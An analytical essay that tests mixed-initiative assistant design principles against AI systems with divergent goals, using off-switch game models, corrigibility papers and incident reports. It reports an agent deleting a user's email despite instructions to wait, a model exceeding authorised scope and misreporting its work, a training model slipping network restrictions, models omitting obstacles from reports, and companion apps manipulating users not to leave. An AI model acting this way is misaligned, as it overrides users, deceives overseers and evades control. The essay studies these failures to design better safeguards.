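| Closes the message | Outlook closes it, but LookOut has to remove the character |
| Ends LookOut's process | Windows |
| Withdraws an online assistant's access to a mailbox | The email service |

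Manual mode leaves the initiative with the user, but only if LookOut follows the setting. A user who doubted that it would could keep the program closed and open it only when needed. This would be slower, and the user would lose the red check mark, because LookOut has to read the messages to determine when it would have acted.

External controls have limits too. Ending a process helps only if the user notices that something is wrong and reaches the control in time, and if no second copy is running elsewhere. It does not undo what the program has already done. If the assistant runs on its provider's servers, the user has no process to end and can only withdraw the assistant's access. A control outside the assistant may still be made by the assistant's provider. Microsoft made LookOut, Outlook and Windows, so ending the process protects the user better against a faulty LookOut than against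 Microsoft.

### Starting a service does not direct it

Suppose the user clicks the icon while reading the colleague's message about the budget. The click makes it almost certain that the user wants to schedule something, so a private benefit can no longer affect whether LookOut acts, but it can still affect how. If a conference centre paid LookOut's makers for bookings, the draft appointment might include a room that the user has to pay for, even though the colleague's office would have been suitable.

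In the flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues, the travellers started the conversation by asking for a recommendation, but this did not stop most models from favouring the sponsored flight.

An assistant may also have a reason to do a task badly. A user can start the service directly and with little effort by asking a shop's assistant to cancel a subscription, but the assistant can still misunderstand, offer a discount, or report that cancellation is unavailable. The user can stop the assistant through the operating system, which can end a program against its makers' interests, but no operating system command makes a program do its best, so the user can only request good work.

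### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could not stop an agent from deleting her email by messaging it. She was running OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate other programs, on a Mac mini. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that she then told it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

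The real inbox was much larger. The agent ran short of room for its working text and compacted it, replacing earlier material with a shorter version. The Daily Star reports that the agent lost the instruction to wait at this point and began deleting and archiving emails in bulk. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue says she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini". She ended its processes there, and the deletions stopped.

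The accounts are all based on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and they agree that messages failed to stop the agent and that ending the processes worked. They differ in detail. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails despite repeated attempts to stop it, Tom's Hardware reports two orders to stop, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says more cautiously that the agent "attempted" to delete the emails.

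This looks like an error. Nobody gained from the deletions, and an agent that has lost an instruction to wait may delete old mail while trying to tidy up as asked. The lost instruction doesn't explain why the later messages failed, but an agent that reads new messages only between long batches of commands would behave this way whatever its goal. So a request can fail even when the user and the agent have no conflict of interest.

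Yue's original instruction was also a request, kept in the same working text as everything else the agent had to track. If she had given the agent permission to read her mail but not to delete it, the email service would have enforced the rule, and compaction could not have removed it.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait. It replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that it also promised this would not happen again. Yue had just restated the instruction in her question, so the agent could have made the same confession whether or not the original instruction was lost. The confession therefore doesn't rule out the explanation that the instruction was lost, although the two seem to conflict. The promise is no better as evidence, because making it required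 nothing of the agent.

### The off-switch game

OpenClaw apparently had no reason to keep going. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a system that did have a reason, and could ignore a stop request, would still do better by obeying. It starts from the observation that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

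The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot has one action in mind, which is worth some amount U to the human. U may be positive or negative. The human knows which, but the robot has only probabilities. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch, so that the human gets U;
- announce the action and wait, so that the human either lets it go ahead and gets U, or switches the robot off and gets 0;
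- switch itself off, so that the human gets 0.

The robot aims to maximize the human's payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, and so allows the action exactly when U is not negative, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other two options. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both of the others.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, the user can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, the user allows the good action and stops the bad one, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If it switches itself off, the user gets 0. Waiting is better than acting by 4, which is the harm of 10 that the user prevents multiplied by its probability of 0.4.

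The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes surer that its action is good. If the probability is 0.99, acting yields 9.8 and waiting 9.9. A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the user's decision and no positive reason to wait for it. Making the robot as unsure as possible wouldn't solve this, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that keeping it deferential reduces its usefulness more when it has more options.

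The theorem also has conditions that a real assistant may not meet. Waiting must carry no penalty, and the game must be played only once. The user's decision must be the robot's only source of information about U; otherwise, the robot might disable the switch, learn about U another way, and then decide. Most importantly, the robot must have no aim except the user's benefit, a premise Horvitz leaves implicit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it explicit, writing that the model contains no "inherent" misalignment between the two players.

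### A robot with something to gain

Suppose the robot also gets a payoff V, which the user does not share, whenever the action goes ahead. The model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not include V, which plays the same role here as the private benefit in the calendar example.

Acting at once is now worth 2 + V to the robot. Waiting is worth 6 + 0.6V, because the user lets the action go ahead only six times in ten. The difference in favour of waiting is

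0.4 × (10 − V)

so the robot still waits as long as V is below 10. In the bad case, the action is worth −10 + V to the robot, which is negative for any V below 10. The robot too would then rather not act in the case that the user would stop. It values the good case more than the user does and minds the bad case less, but both sides agree on which case is which. Partly shared goals can therefore be enough for a stop request to work.

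The same condition applies to persuasion. A robot that would lose by carrying out the bad action has no reason to talk the user into allowing it. If V is above 10, the robot gains by bypassing the user or, if it can't, by misleading them.

The limit of 10 holds however likely the bad case is, but it changes with the other conditions. If waiting carries a penalty of 1, for example because the opportunity may pass, the robot waits only while V is below 7.5. A robot that can sort actions by their stakes will also defer selectively. Suppose half of its actions are minor, worth 4 or −4 to the user, and half are major, worth 16 or −16, with good and bad equally likely in each group. With V at 8, a robot that can't tell minor from major waits every time, because the harm the user would prevent averages 10. A robot that can tell them apart waits only on the major ones. Its user would see it obey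 whenever the stakes were high and might reasonably conclude that it always obeyed.

This assumes that the robot gives the user's payoff full weight alongside its own. If it gave the user's payoff no weight, any positive V would make bypassing the user worthwhile.

### Users who make mistakes

A robot that serves the user's goals may also have a reason to bypass a user who decides badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. They model a user who errs mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any pattern of mistakes by using separate probabilities that the user decides wrongly when the action is good and when it is bad.

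If the user in the running example has a 10% chance of stopping a good action and a 10% chance of allowing a bad one, the value of waiting falls from 6 to 5. The last column below again uses the added payoff V.

| How often the user decides wrongly | Value of waiting to the user | The robot waits if V is below |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 5 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 4 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 3 | 2.2 |
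| 40% | 2 | 0 |

If the user errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth no more than acting at once, even for a robot with no payoff of its own. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the fewer mistakes the user can make before waiting becomes the worse choice. If it puts the probability at 0.9, it does better to bypass any user who errs more than 10% of the time. A well-meaning system therefore has more reason to overrule people as its confidence grows, whether or not its accuracy has improved. The user can't easily tell whether such a system overrules them because it rates their judgement poorly or because it has a payoff of its own.

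### Systems with the wrong beliefs

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot whose goal is to serve the human but which has a programming error in how it represents the human's values. (The off-switch game builds on CIRL, a theory of cooperative learning.) The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a reversed sign in its code makes it count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot always takes the risky action, since 2 and 54 are both greater than 1.

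In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and the outcome is −50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever instructions the human gives.

Adding a stop instruction changes nothing, because the faulty robot calculates that stopping would forfeit a good outcome. The robot considers several things the human might want, but none of them is what the human actually wants, so it misreads any order to stop.

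Carey then supposes the designers hard-code the robot to shut down when told. The human can now order the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky path anyway, order it to stop. The human gets 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the stop instruction is unavailable, it takes that route, and the human again loses on average.

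Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help either. A large reward makes it shut down every time, even when it has no fault. A reward that merely compensates it for stopping works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button brings even a small gain.

Carey concludes that the theorems about deferential robots are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". The argument for the button is that designers have to get only one small module right, whereas deference through uncertainty requires them to get the robot's whole picture of human values right. Hard-coding the button is effectively an external control, and its main condition is that the system must have no way around it.

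### What the system knows and the user doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that a robot may do best by avoiding shutdown even when it has exactly the same goals as the human and the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is of the older or newer type, and the user doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

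| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. A user with version 1.0 refuses because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, while a user with version 2.0 has an average of +2 and agrees. Over the four combinations, the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

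Now suppose the assistant runs older code without asking, since that can do little harm, and asks only about newer code. The payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The user now knows that any code the assistant asks about is newer, so a user with version 1.0 refuses at the right time. An assistant that shares the user's goal should therefore sometimes act without permission.

Letting the assistant say which type of code it has would be better still. The user could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But they also construct cases in which giving the user more information, or letting the assistant send only a limited message, makes the best possible assistant defer less often.

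Real assistants usually know things that their users don't, such as the contents of a hundred web pages. So acting without asking doesn't prove that an assistant has a different goal from the user's. But an assistant that does have a different goal can use its extra knowledge as a plausible excuse, and the user can check that excuse only by seeing what the assistant saw.

### Putting obedience above the task

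Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, abandons the approach of using uncertainty to make a system obey. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi first proves that no single reward can make a system meet all the usual criteria for corrigibility in every environment where the system can tamper with its own reward and some disasters earn it points. The criteria include obeying the off switch, not interfering with it, and building only successors that also obey it.

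The proposed system has five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding drastic changes, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh waiting for the human. In the running example, a robot with V at 15 gets 17 from acting and 15 from waiting, so it bypasses the user. If waiting also scores +1, acting scores −1, and the weight on this score is 100, waiting comes out ahead by 198. With a large enough weight, waiting outscores acting for any limited private payoff.

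This is the most direct answer to the problems raised by Carey and by Garber and colleagues, because the robot defers regardless of what it believes about the user's values or judgement. But it also waits for permission whenever it can, which removes much of the reason for having an assistant that takes the initiative. In the file example, it would earn 1 instead of 1.75 unless it also told the user the type of code. Nayebi's truthfulness score penalises false statements, but a robot with something to gain could still choose which true statements to make, as the flight-booking assistants did when they left out the sponsorship.

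Nayebi shows that obedience and benefit are separate properties. The human is sure to benefit only if they reliably switch the robot off when its action would do harm. If a developer trains the five scores from data, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors. The design protects a user only if the developer adopts it, and a provider that profits from disobedience has no reason to do so.

In *The Veto Variable*, a single-author preprint, Clark (2026) asks what a system gains by weakening people's power to stop it. Clark considers a system that treats its goal as settled, meaning it expects no human intervention to teach it anything or catch its mistakes. Every intervention is then a pure loss to the system. If it expects people to block one in ten useful actions, each worth 10, it loses 1 per action on average, so it gains by making refusals rarer.

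This holds even for a benign goal. A system whose goal is human welfare has no reason to harm people, but it may have a reason to make itself indispensable or to influence the few who control the off switch, so that nobody presses it even though it still works. Clark's more detailed estimates of when this would benefit the system rest on assumed values, as Clark admits in the preprint. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that is unsure of its goal or expects people to correct its errors, because Clark thinks such a system would prefer to defer to them. Clark calls it an open question whether today's trained systems treat shutdown as undesirable at all. Researchers have reported that some language models resist shutdown in artificial tests, but they disagree about what this implies for ordinary use.

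### Farewells to companion apps

A system can benefit from discouraging people from turning it off, even when they remain able to do so. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied this in companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Most of these apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer.

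The researchers collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six popular apps. To simulate a user, they had GPT-4o write four chat messages, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to delay the exit. They found it in 374 replies, or 31%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. Across the other five apps, the share was 37.4%, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

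The most common tactic was to protest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion pleaded that it needed the user, or hinted at something the user would miss. In about one in eight manipulative replies, the companion acted as if it could physically hold the user back.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each participant received one of six replies, five of them based on tactics from the apps. An "End Conversation" button then appeared, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

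| Reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the manipulative replies drew. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes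 of conversation as after 15.

The delays were short and all the participants were paid, so the experiments can't show how much time people lose in their own lives. The audit also can't establish that the companies intended the replies. Users create the characters on some of the apps, and a language model playing a possessive lover may produce such lines without anyone asking for them. The absence of manipulation in Flourish fits the explanation that commercial incentives matter, but one app is weak evidence.

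The button was a control external to the companion, since nothing the companion wrote could disable it. Its replies influenced the user instead. A farewell tells the companion that the user is about to leave and gives it a turn to respond. Clicking a button or closing the app does neither. In the three sets of real conversations the researchers checked, between 77% and 89% of conversations contained no goodbye. LookOut's "go away" has the same weakness as a farewell, although LookOut's character only nods in response.

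Companies can't rely on users to punish the practice. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. The grabbing and pleading replies put many people off, but the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, put them off no more than a neutral goodbye did.

### Verdicts on the two halves of principle 6

Efficient invocation lets the user get help when the system has failed to offer any, but it relies on the shared-goal assumption because the quality of that help depends on what guides the system once it has started. A service that runs only when the user starts it offers more protection than the principle asks for, because it can't start an interaction on its own. That protection holds only if something other than the service, such as the operating system, keeps it from running at other times.

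Efficient termination protects the user only if the control is external, the system can't avoid it, and the user can reach it in time without having to discuss it with the system first. Users can test this by giving the assistant a long, harmless task, stopping it halfway from a device they would normally use, such as a phone, and checking that nothing changes afterwards. If users can only ask the system to stop, they also need it to receive the request, understand it, and have more to lose than gain by carrying on. They can test whether it receives and understands the request, but they seldom know what the system or its provider stands to gain.

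## Limiting and correcting wrong actions

Ending OpenClaw's processes did not restore the email that the agent had already deleted from Summer Yue's inbox. Under Principles 7, 8 and 9, which address this kind of damage, designers should limit the harm from wrong guesses, have the system attempt less when it is less certain, and let the user correct its output.

### How far cheap mistakes protect the user

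Horvitz mentions that offers can time out and that users can refuse them with natural gestures, both of which make a wrong guess less disruptive. A LookOut user who ignores an offer and moves on to the next email therefore doesn't need to do anything else to dismiss it.

In the running example, the user loses 0.6 (l) from an unwanted calendar and gains 0.6 (g) from a wanted one. A smaller window or an easier refusal would reduce l. The table shows how much LookOut adds for the user, compared with having no assistant, if probabilities are spread evenly. The last column is for a program whose private benefit is so large that it opens the calendar over every message.

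| User's loss from an unwanted calendar | Honest LookOut adds | LookOut that always opens the calendar adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.20 |

When mistakes do less harm, both programs open the calendar more readily, and a smaller private benefit is enough to make the biased one open it every time. But the bias can harm the user by at most l²/(2(l + g)) per message, and this limit falls from 0.15 to 0.025 as l falls from 0.6 to 0.2. When l is 0.2, even a program that always opens the calendar is worth having.

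This limit depends on the user's actual loss, regardless of the figure the program uses in its calculation. It also applies to each message separately, so, like Gumbo's formula, it doesn't account for how needless interruptions add up.

A time-out protects the user only if the program treats no response as a refusal. Suppose an assistant announces that it will book the meeting in ten seconds unless the user objects. That offer also has a timer and an easy way to refuse, but a user who has stepped away will return to find the meeting booked. LookOut runs its own timer, so an offer lapses only if LookOut is designed to let it. An operating system could enforce the same rule from outside by closing any program's offer after a fixed time and blocking the action unless the user had agreed.

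### A draft, a sent email and a disclosed secret

An assistant's wrong actions do the least harm when the user can reverse them. Reversal protects the user in the same way whether the assistant misunderstood them or was serving somebody else, but only if something other than the assistant carries it out and the user notices the harm while reversal is still possible.

A draft appointment easily meets both conditions. Outlook displays its fields, and nothing enters the calendar until the user saves. But Horvitz describes no barrier in Outlook that would have prevented LookOut from saving the appointment itself, so saving may have been left to the user only because LookOut's designers chose to do so. Even a saved appointment is easy to undo, unless saving it also sends invitations to colleagues.

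Some email services hold an outgoing message briefly so that the sender can cancel it. Once the message reaches a server that someone else runs, the sender's service can't remove it, and the recipient may already have read it.

Suppose a wrong email causes the user a loss of 10, cancelling it causes a loss of 1, and the service holds every message for ten minutes. If the user notices a wrong email in time 80% of the time, the average loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. This is a reasonable estimate for an assistant that makes unintentional mistakes at all hours. An assistant with something to gain from the email could send it when the user is in a meeting. If the user then notices in time only 10% of the time, the average loss rises to 9.1, and the hold barely helps. The email service enforces the delay in both cases, but the assistant chooses when it begins. Holding each message until the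 user releases it would remove this advantage, because the email would in effect be a draft again.

Disclosed private data can't be recalled. If an assistant tells an insurer about a user's illness, the insurer can delete the file, but the user can't confirm that no copy exists or make anyone forget. The user may also never notice the disclosure, since the only visible effect could be a higher quote a year later. A user can make a leaked password or bank card number useless by changing the password or cancelling the card, but can't do the same with a diagnosis. An assistant that runs on its provider's servers discloses data to the provider as soon as it reads the data, before it has done anything the user might want to undo.

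The only way to limit the harm from a wrong guess about disclosing data is to prevent the disclosure. The user can keep the data where the assistant can't read it, or use other software to stop the assistant from sending it.

### Doing less when unsure

Principle 8 reduces damage in advance. When LookOut can't find an exact day and time in a message, it shows the most relevant day, week or month instead. It recognises phrases such as "later in the week" and "within a couple of weeks", and has approximate times for breakfast and dinner. Horvitz prefers "doing less" correctly because the user has to undo a wrong precise answer before looking for the right one.

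A small calculation shows when doing less is better. Suppose a message seems to suggest Thursday. A draft appointment for Thursday is worth 1 to the user if Thursday is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, while a view of the whole week is worth 0.7 either way. With q as the probability that Thursday is right, the draft is better when

q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.7

which means when q is above 0.625. At 50%, LookOut should show the week.

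Suppose a conference centre pays LookOut's makers for every draft that names a day, because such a draft can include a room, and the program counts the payment as 0.2. The program will then draft an appointment whenever q is above 0.375. When q is 0.5, it proposes Thursday, and the user sees only a suggestion that looks confident.

The protection in principle 8 therefore depends on the program to estimate its own uncertainty and limit itself accordingly. A program with a different goal from the user's can overstate its certainty when being precise serves that goal, or claim to be unsure when doing less serves it. For example, the shop's assistant might claim to be unsure when a user asks it to cancel a subscription.

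Permissions also limit what a program can do, regardless of its certainty or its goal. If an email service allows an assistant to write drafts but not send them, the service will refuse to send a message whether the assistant puts its certainty at 60% or 99%.

Permissions are crude because they usually apply to types of action. An assistant allowed to create appointments can create them on the wrong day, and one forbidden to send email can't send even a message the user would have wanted sent. No permission could make LookOut show a week of the calendar for one message and an hour for the next, since the right precision depends on what each message says. A user would want both a program that scales its help to its certainty and a limit that holds if the program misjudges or misreports that certainty.

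### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably limit itself. The company had planned to release it in October for long tasks with little human help. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* gives the fullest account. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. The first was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and at times it turned to external tools and services even where this might be unsafe. The second was honesty, as it did not always tell users the truth about what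 it had and hadn't done.

The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and pursuing a task "even when it hits friction". This trade-off complicates principle 8, because an assistant that does less when it is unsure may look the same to a grader as one that gives up. Training against laziness could therefore also train away restraint. OpenAI has not said that this happened. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the company still had to investigate what caused the regression.

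Much else about the decision is not public. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name the two evaluations in which the model did worse. The accounts also give no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the model exceeded its scope in one task in ten or one in ten thousand. They also can't tell whether the model misjudged what its users had authorised or represented the limit correctly and carried on anyway. The false reports make the second explanation more worrying, but a model can also misreport its work by mistake.

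GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.1 Astra, had seemed better at restraining itself. OpenAI had found it stronger than an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. Yet according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers. The tests were simulations and touched no real systems. The two findings can both be true, because a model may respect limits in one kind of task and not in another. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

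Enforced limits can fail too. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline during training got through a gap in the network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. With an enforced limit, though, engineers can find the gap, close it and test whether it stays closed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

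The successor to the withheld model came out on 17 November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), before using GPT-6.2 Astra more widely inside the company, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. These enforced limits protect OpenAI's own systems. Someone who gives the model access to a mailbox still needs a limit that the email service enforces.

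### What a partial check can catch

Refining a result, as principle 9 recommends, is easy in LookOut because an appointment has only a few fields, they are all on the screen, and the user knows roughly what they should contain.

A longer result is harder to refine because few people check all of it. Suppose an assistant fills in a travel booking with 20 fields and gets one wrong, and the user always checks the same five: the two dates, the destination, the name and the price. If the error is equally likely to be in any field, the user has a 25% chance of catching it. If the error is always in one of the other 15, such as the baggage option or the cancellation terms, the chance is zero. The user does the same amount of work in both cases and cannot tell which applies.

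A user who picks five fields at random each time has a 25% chance wherever the error is. Over ten bookings, the chance of catching at least one error rises to 94%, whereas someone who always checks the same five fields might never catch any. Random checks can also deter a provider that places errors on purpose. If it gains v from an error that goes unnoticed and loses f when the user finds one, placing the error stops paying when

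0.25 × f > 0.75 × v

so being caught has to cost the provider more than three times what it gains by getting away with it. The price of random checking is that the user spends less time on the dates, where an honest mistake would do most harm.

Errors can become concentrated in the unchecked fields without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains the assistant on users' corrections. Errors are at first spread evenly over the 20 fields, and all users check the same five. Training removes the errors that users catch. By the end, the assistant makes fewer errors and users find none, but 15 out of 20 bookings still contain one. Ordinary training on users' approval can have this effect, and it could make a well-meant assistant's mistakes as hard to find as deliberate ones.

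Some errors don't appear in any field on the screen. *Agentic Path Maps*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), describes a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher confirms the price on the aquarium's website and has the agent buy the tickets. On arrival, the group has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was correct under that assumption, and nothing on the screen gave the teacher a reason to question the assumption.

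### Whether people notice

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. In an hour-long session, each person attempted two of three tasks while thinking aloud. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

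Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as when a website's bot defences blocked the agent. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many of its users didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," said one, who thought they might not know the program well enough. Others blamed their computer's security settings. A wrong cancellation term in a finished booking would presumably be harder to spot than these complete standstills, which nobody had tried to hide. Some participants did catch substantive errors, including one who noticed that Manus had recommended courses that didn't exist.

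The participants also found it hard to refine results through the agent. Several thought it quicker to start again than to ask for changes. One complained that Manus or Operator had taken longer to remove a block of text than to create the seven other slides. People wanted to edit the slides directly, and they struggled to say what "better images" would mean. LookOut avoided this difficulty by leaving its results in an ordinary Outlook window, where the user could change a field without explaining why.

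Shome and colleagues chose simple tasks and did not plant errors, so their study can't show what share of faults people catch. The ebook experiment described earlier comes closer to measuring this for one kind of fault. Readers identified few of the promoted titles when the chatbot tried to persuade them and carried no label.

In a related study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured how far people adopt a defensible but unrepresentative result. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics and gave each two questions about data, one on whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and one on whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For both questions, competent analysts can reach results ranging from positive to negative, depending on choices such as which other variables they account for.

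Participants first stated what they believed about two questions. For one, they then saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result, along with its code and the reasons for its choices. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side. Afterwards they stated their beliefs again. The researchers calculated how far each person had moved towards the extreme result, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

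Seeing the alternatives reduced this movement by an estimated 0.28, with an uncertainty range of 0.15 to 0.41. The standardised effect was 0.63, which is very large by the researchers' standard. Final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the possible results. Three analyses provided most of the benefit of nine.

Without help, people seldom thought of the alternatives. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model. All of them could see the reasons and the code for the single analysis, so being able to inspect a result was evidently not enough to make them question it. People may also have relied less on a result that contradicted their beliefs, though there were too few data to be sure. If that holds up, users are least likely to correct an assistant's errors when those errors fit what they already believe.

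Some participants were confused by the task and gave implausible answers, and the researchers departed from their published plan by discarding extreme values. Despite these problems with the measure, the result fits the aquarium story, in which a careful person checked the answer but did not think to check the assumption.

The Claude Code figures given earlier suggest that experienced users often don't review individual actions. The figures don't measure how often users who do review a proposed action approve it unchanged, or how often they should have refused. A high approval rate would be ambiguous, because it could result from a very good agent or a very inattentive user.

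### Logs, comparisons and independent checks

A designer might reply that people can review results with the help of software that records every action, compares versions and checks results automatically. This reply is fairly persuasive, as long as the assistant under review doesn't produce the record.

Logs written by the assistant itself may be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Astra did not always report its actions truthfully, and its successor has a milder form of the same fault. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception", and Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause. A user who reads such a model's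 own account of a booking may not learn that the cheapest airline's website failed to load. A log kept by the calendar or email service doesn't depend on the assistant's account, because the service records each change as it makes it, but it can't record what the assistant left undone. Logs also have to be readable, and Shome and colleagues found that the agents buried important steps in dense, uniform text.

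Comparing versions works well when the assistant edits something that already exists. If it changes three of the 20 fields in a booking, and the booking system marks them, the user can check all three instead of guessing where to look. An entirely new result has no earlier version, so every field would be marked.

Alternatives can take the place of an earlier version, as in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where the researchers chose which alternatives to show from a set that human experts had made. An agent that chose its own alternatives could put the sponsored flight beside two worse ones, which would make the recommendation look better tested than it was.

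An independent check can cover the fields that the user skips. Suppose a second program compares all 20 fields with the user's request and catches 80% of errors in any field. Combined with the user's checks of five fields, it catches 85% of errors if they are spread at random, and 80% if they are all in unchecked fields, where the user alone would catch none. This calculation assumes that the assistant and the checker fail independently. If the same developer trained both in the same way, the checker may miss exactly the errors that the assistant makes. If the provider has an interest in the result, the checker has to come from somebody else and needs its own source for facts such as the prices of other flights.

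Participants in the experiment spent about 138 seconds longer when they had several analyses to look at, and they found the task more demanding. The extra time is reasonable for a medical decision or a large purchase. But reviewing several analyses before scheduling an appointment would probably take longer than opening the calendar by hand, which would defeat the purpose of the assistant.

### Verdicts on principles 7, 8 and 9

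Limiting the harm from wrong guesses, as Principle 7 recommends, protects users under two conditions, whether the assistant makes a mistake or has different goals from theirs. Software outside the assistant must enforce the limit or reverse the action, and the user must be able to notice the harm before it becomes permanent. A draft appointment meets these conditions when only the user can save it. An email meets them only while the email service delays sending it, and disclosed data never meets them. Users can test the first condition by letting the assistant make a harmless change, switching the assistant off, and then trying to reverse the change.

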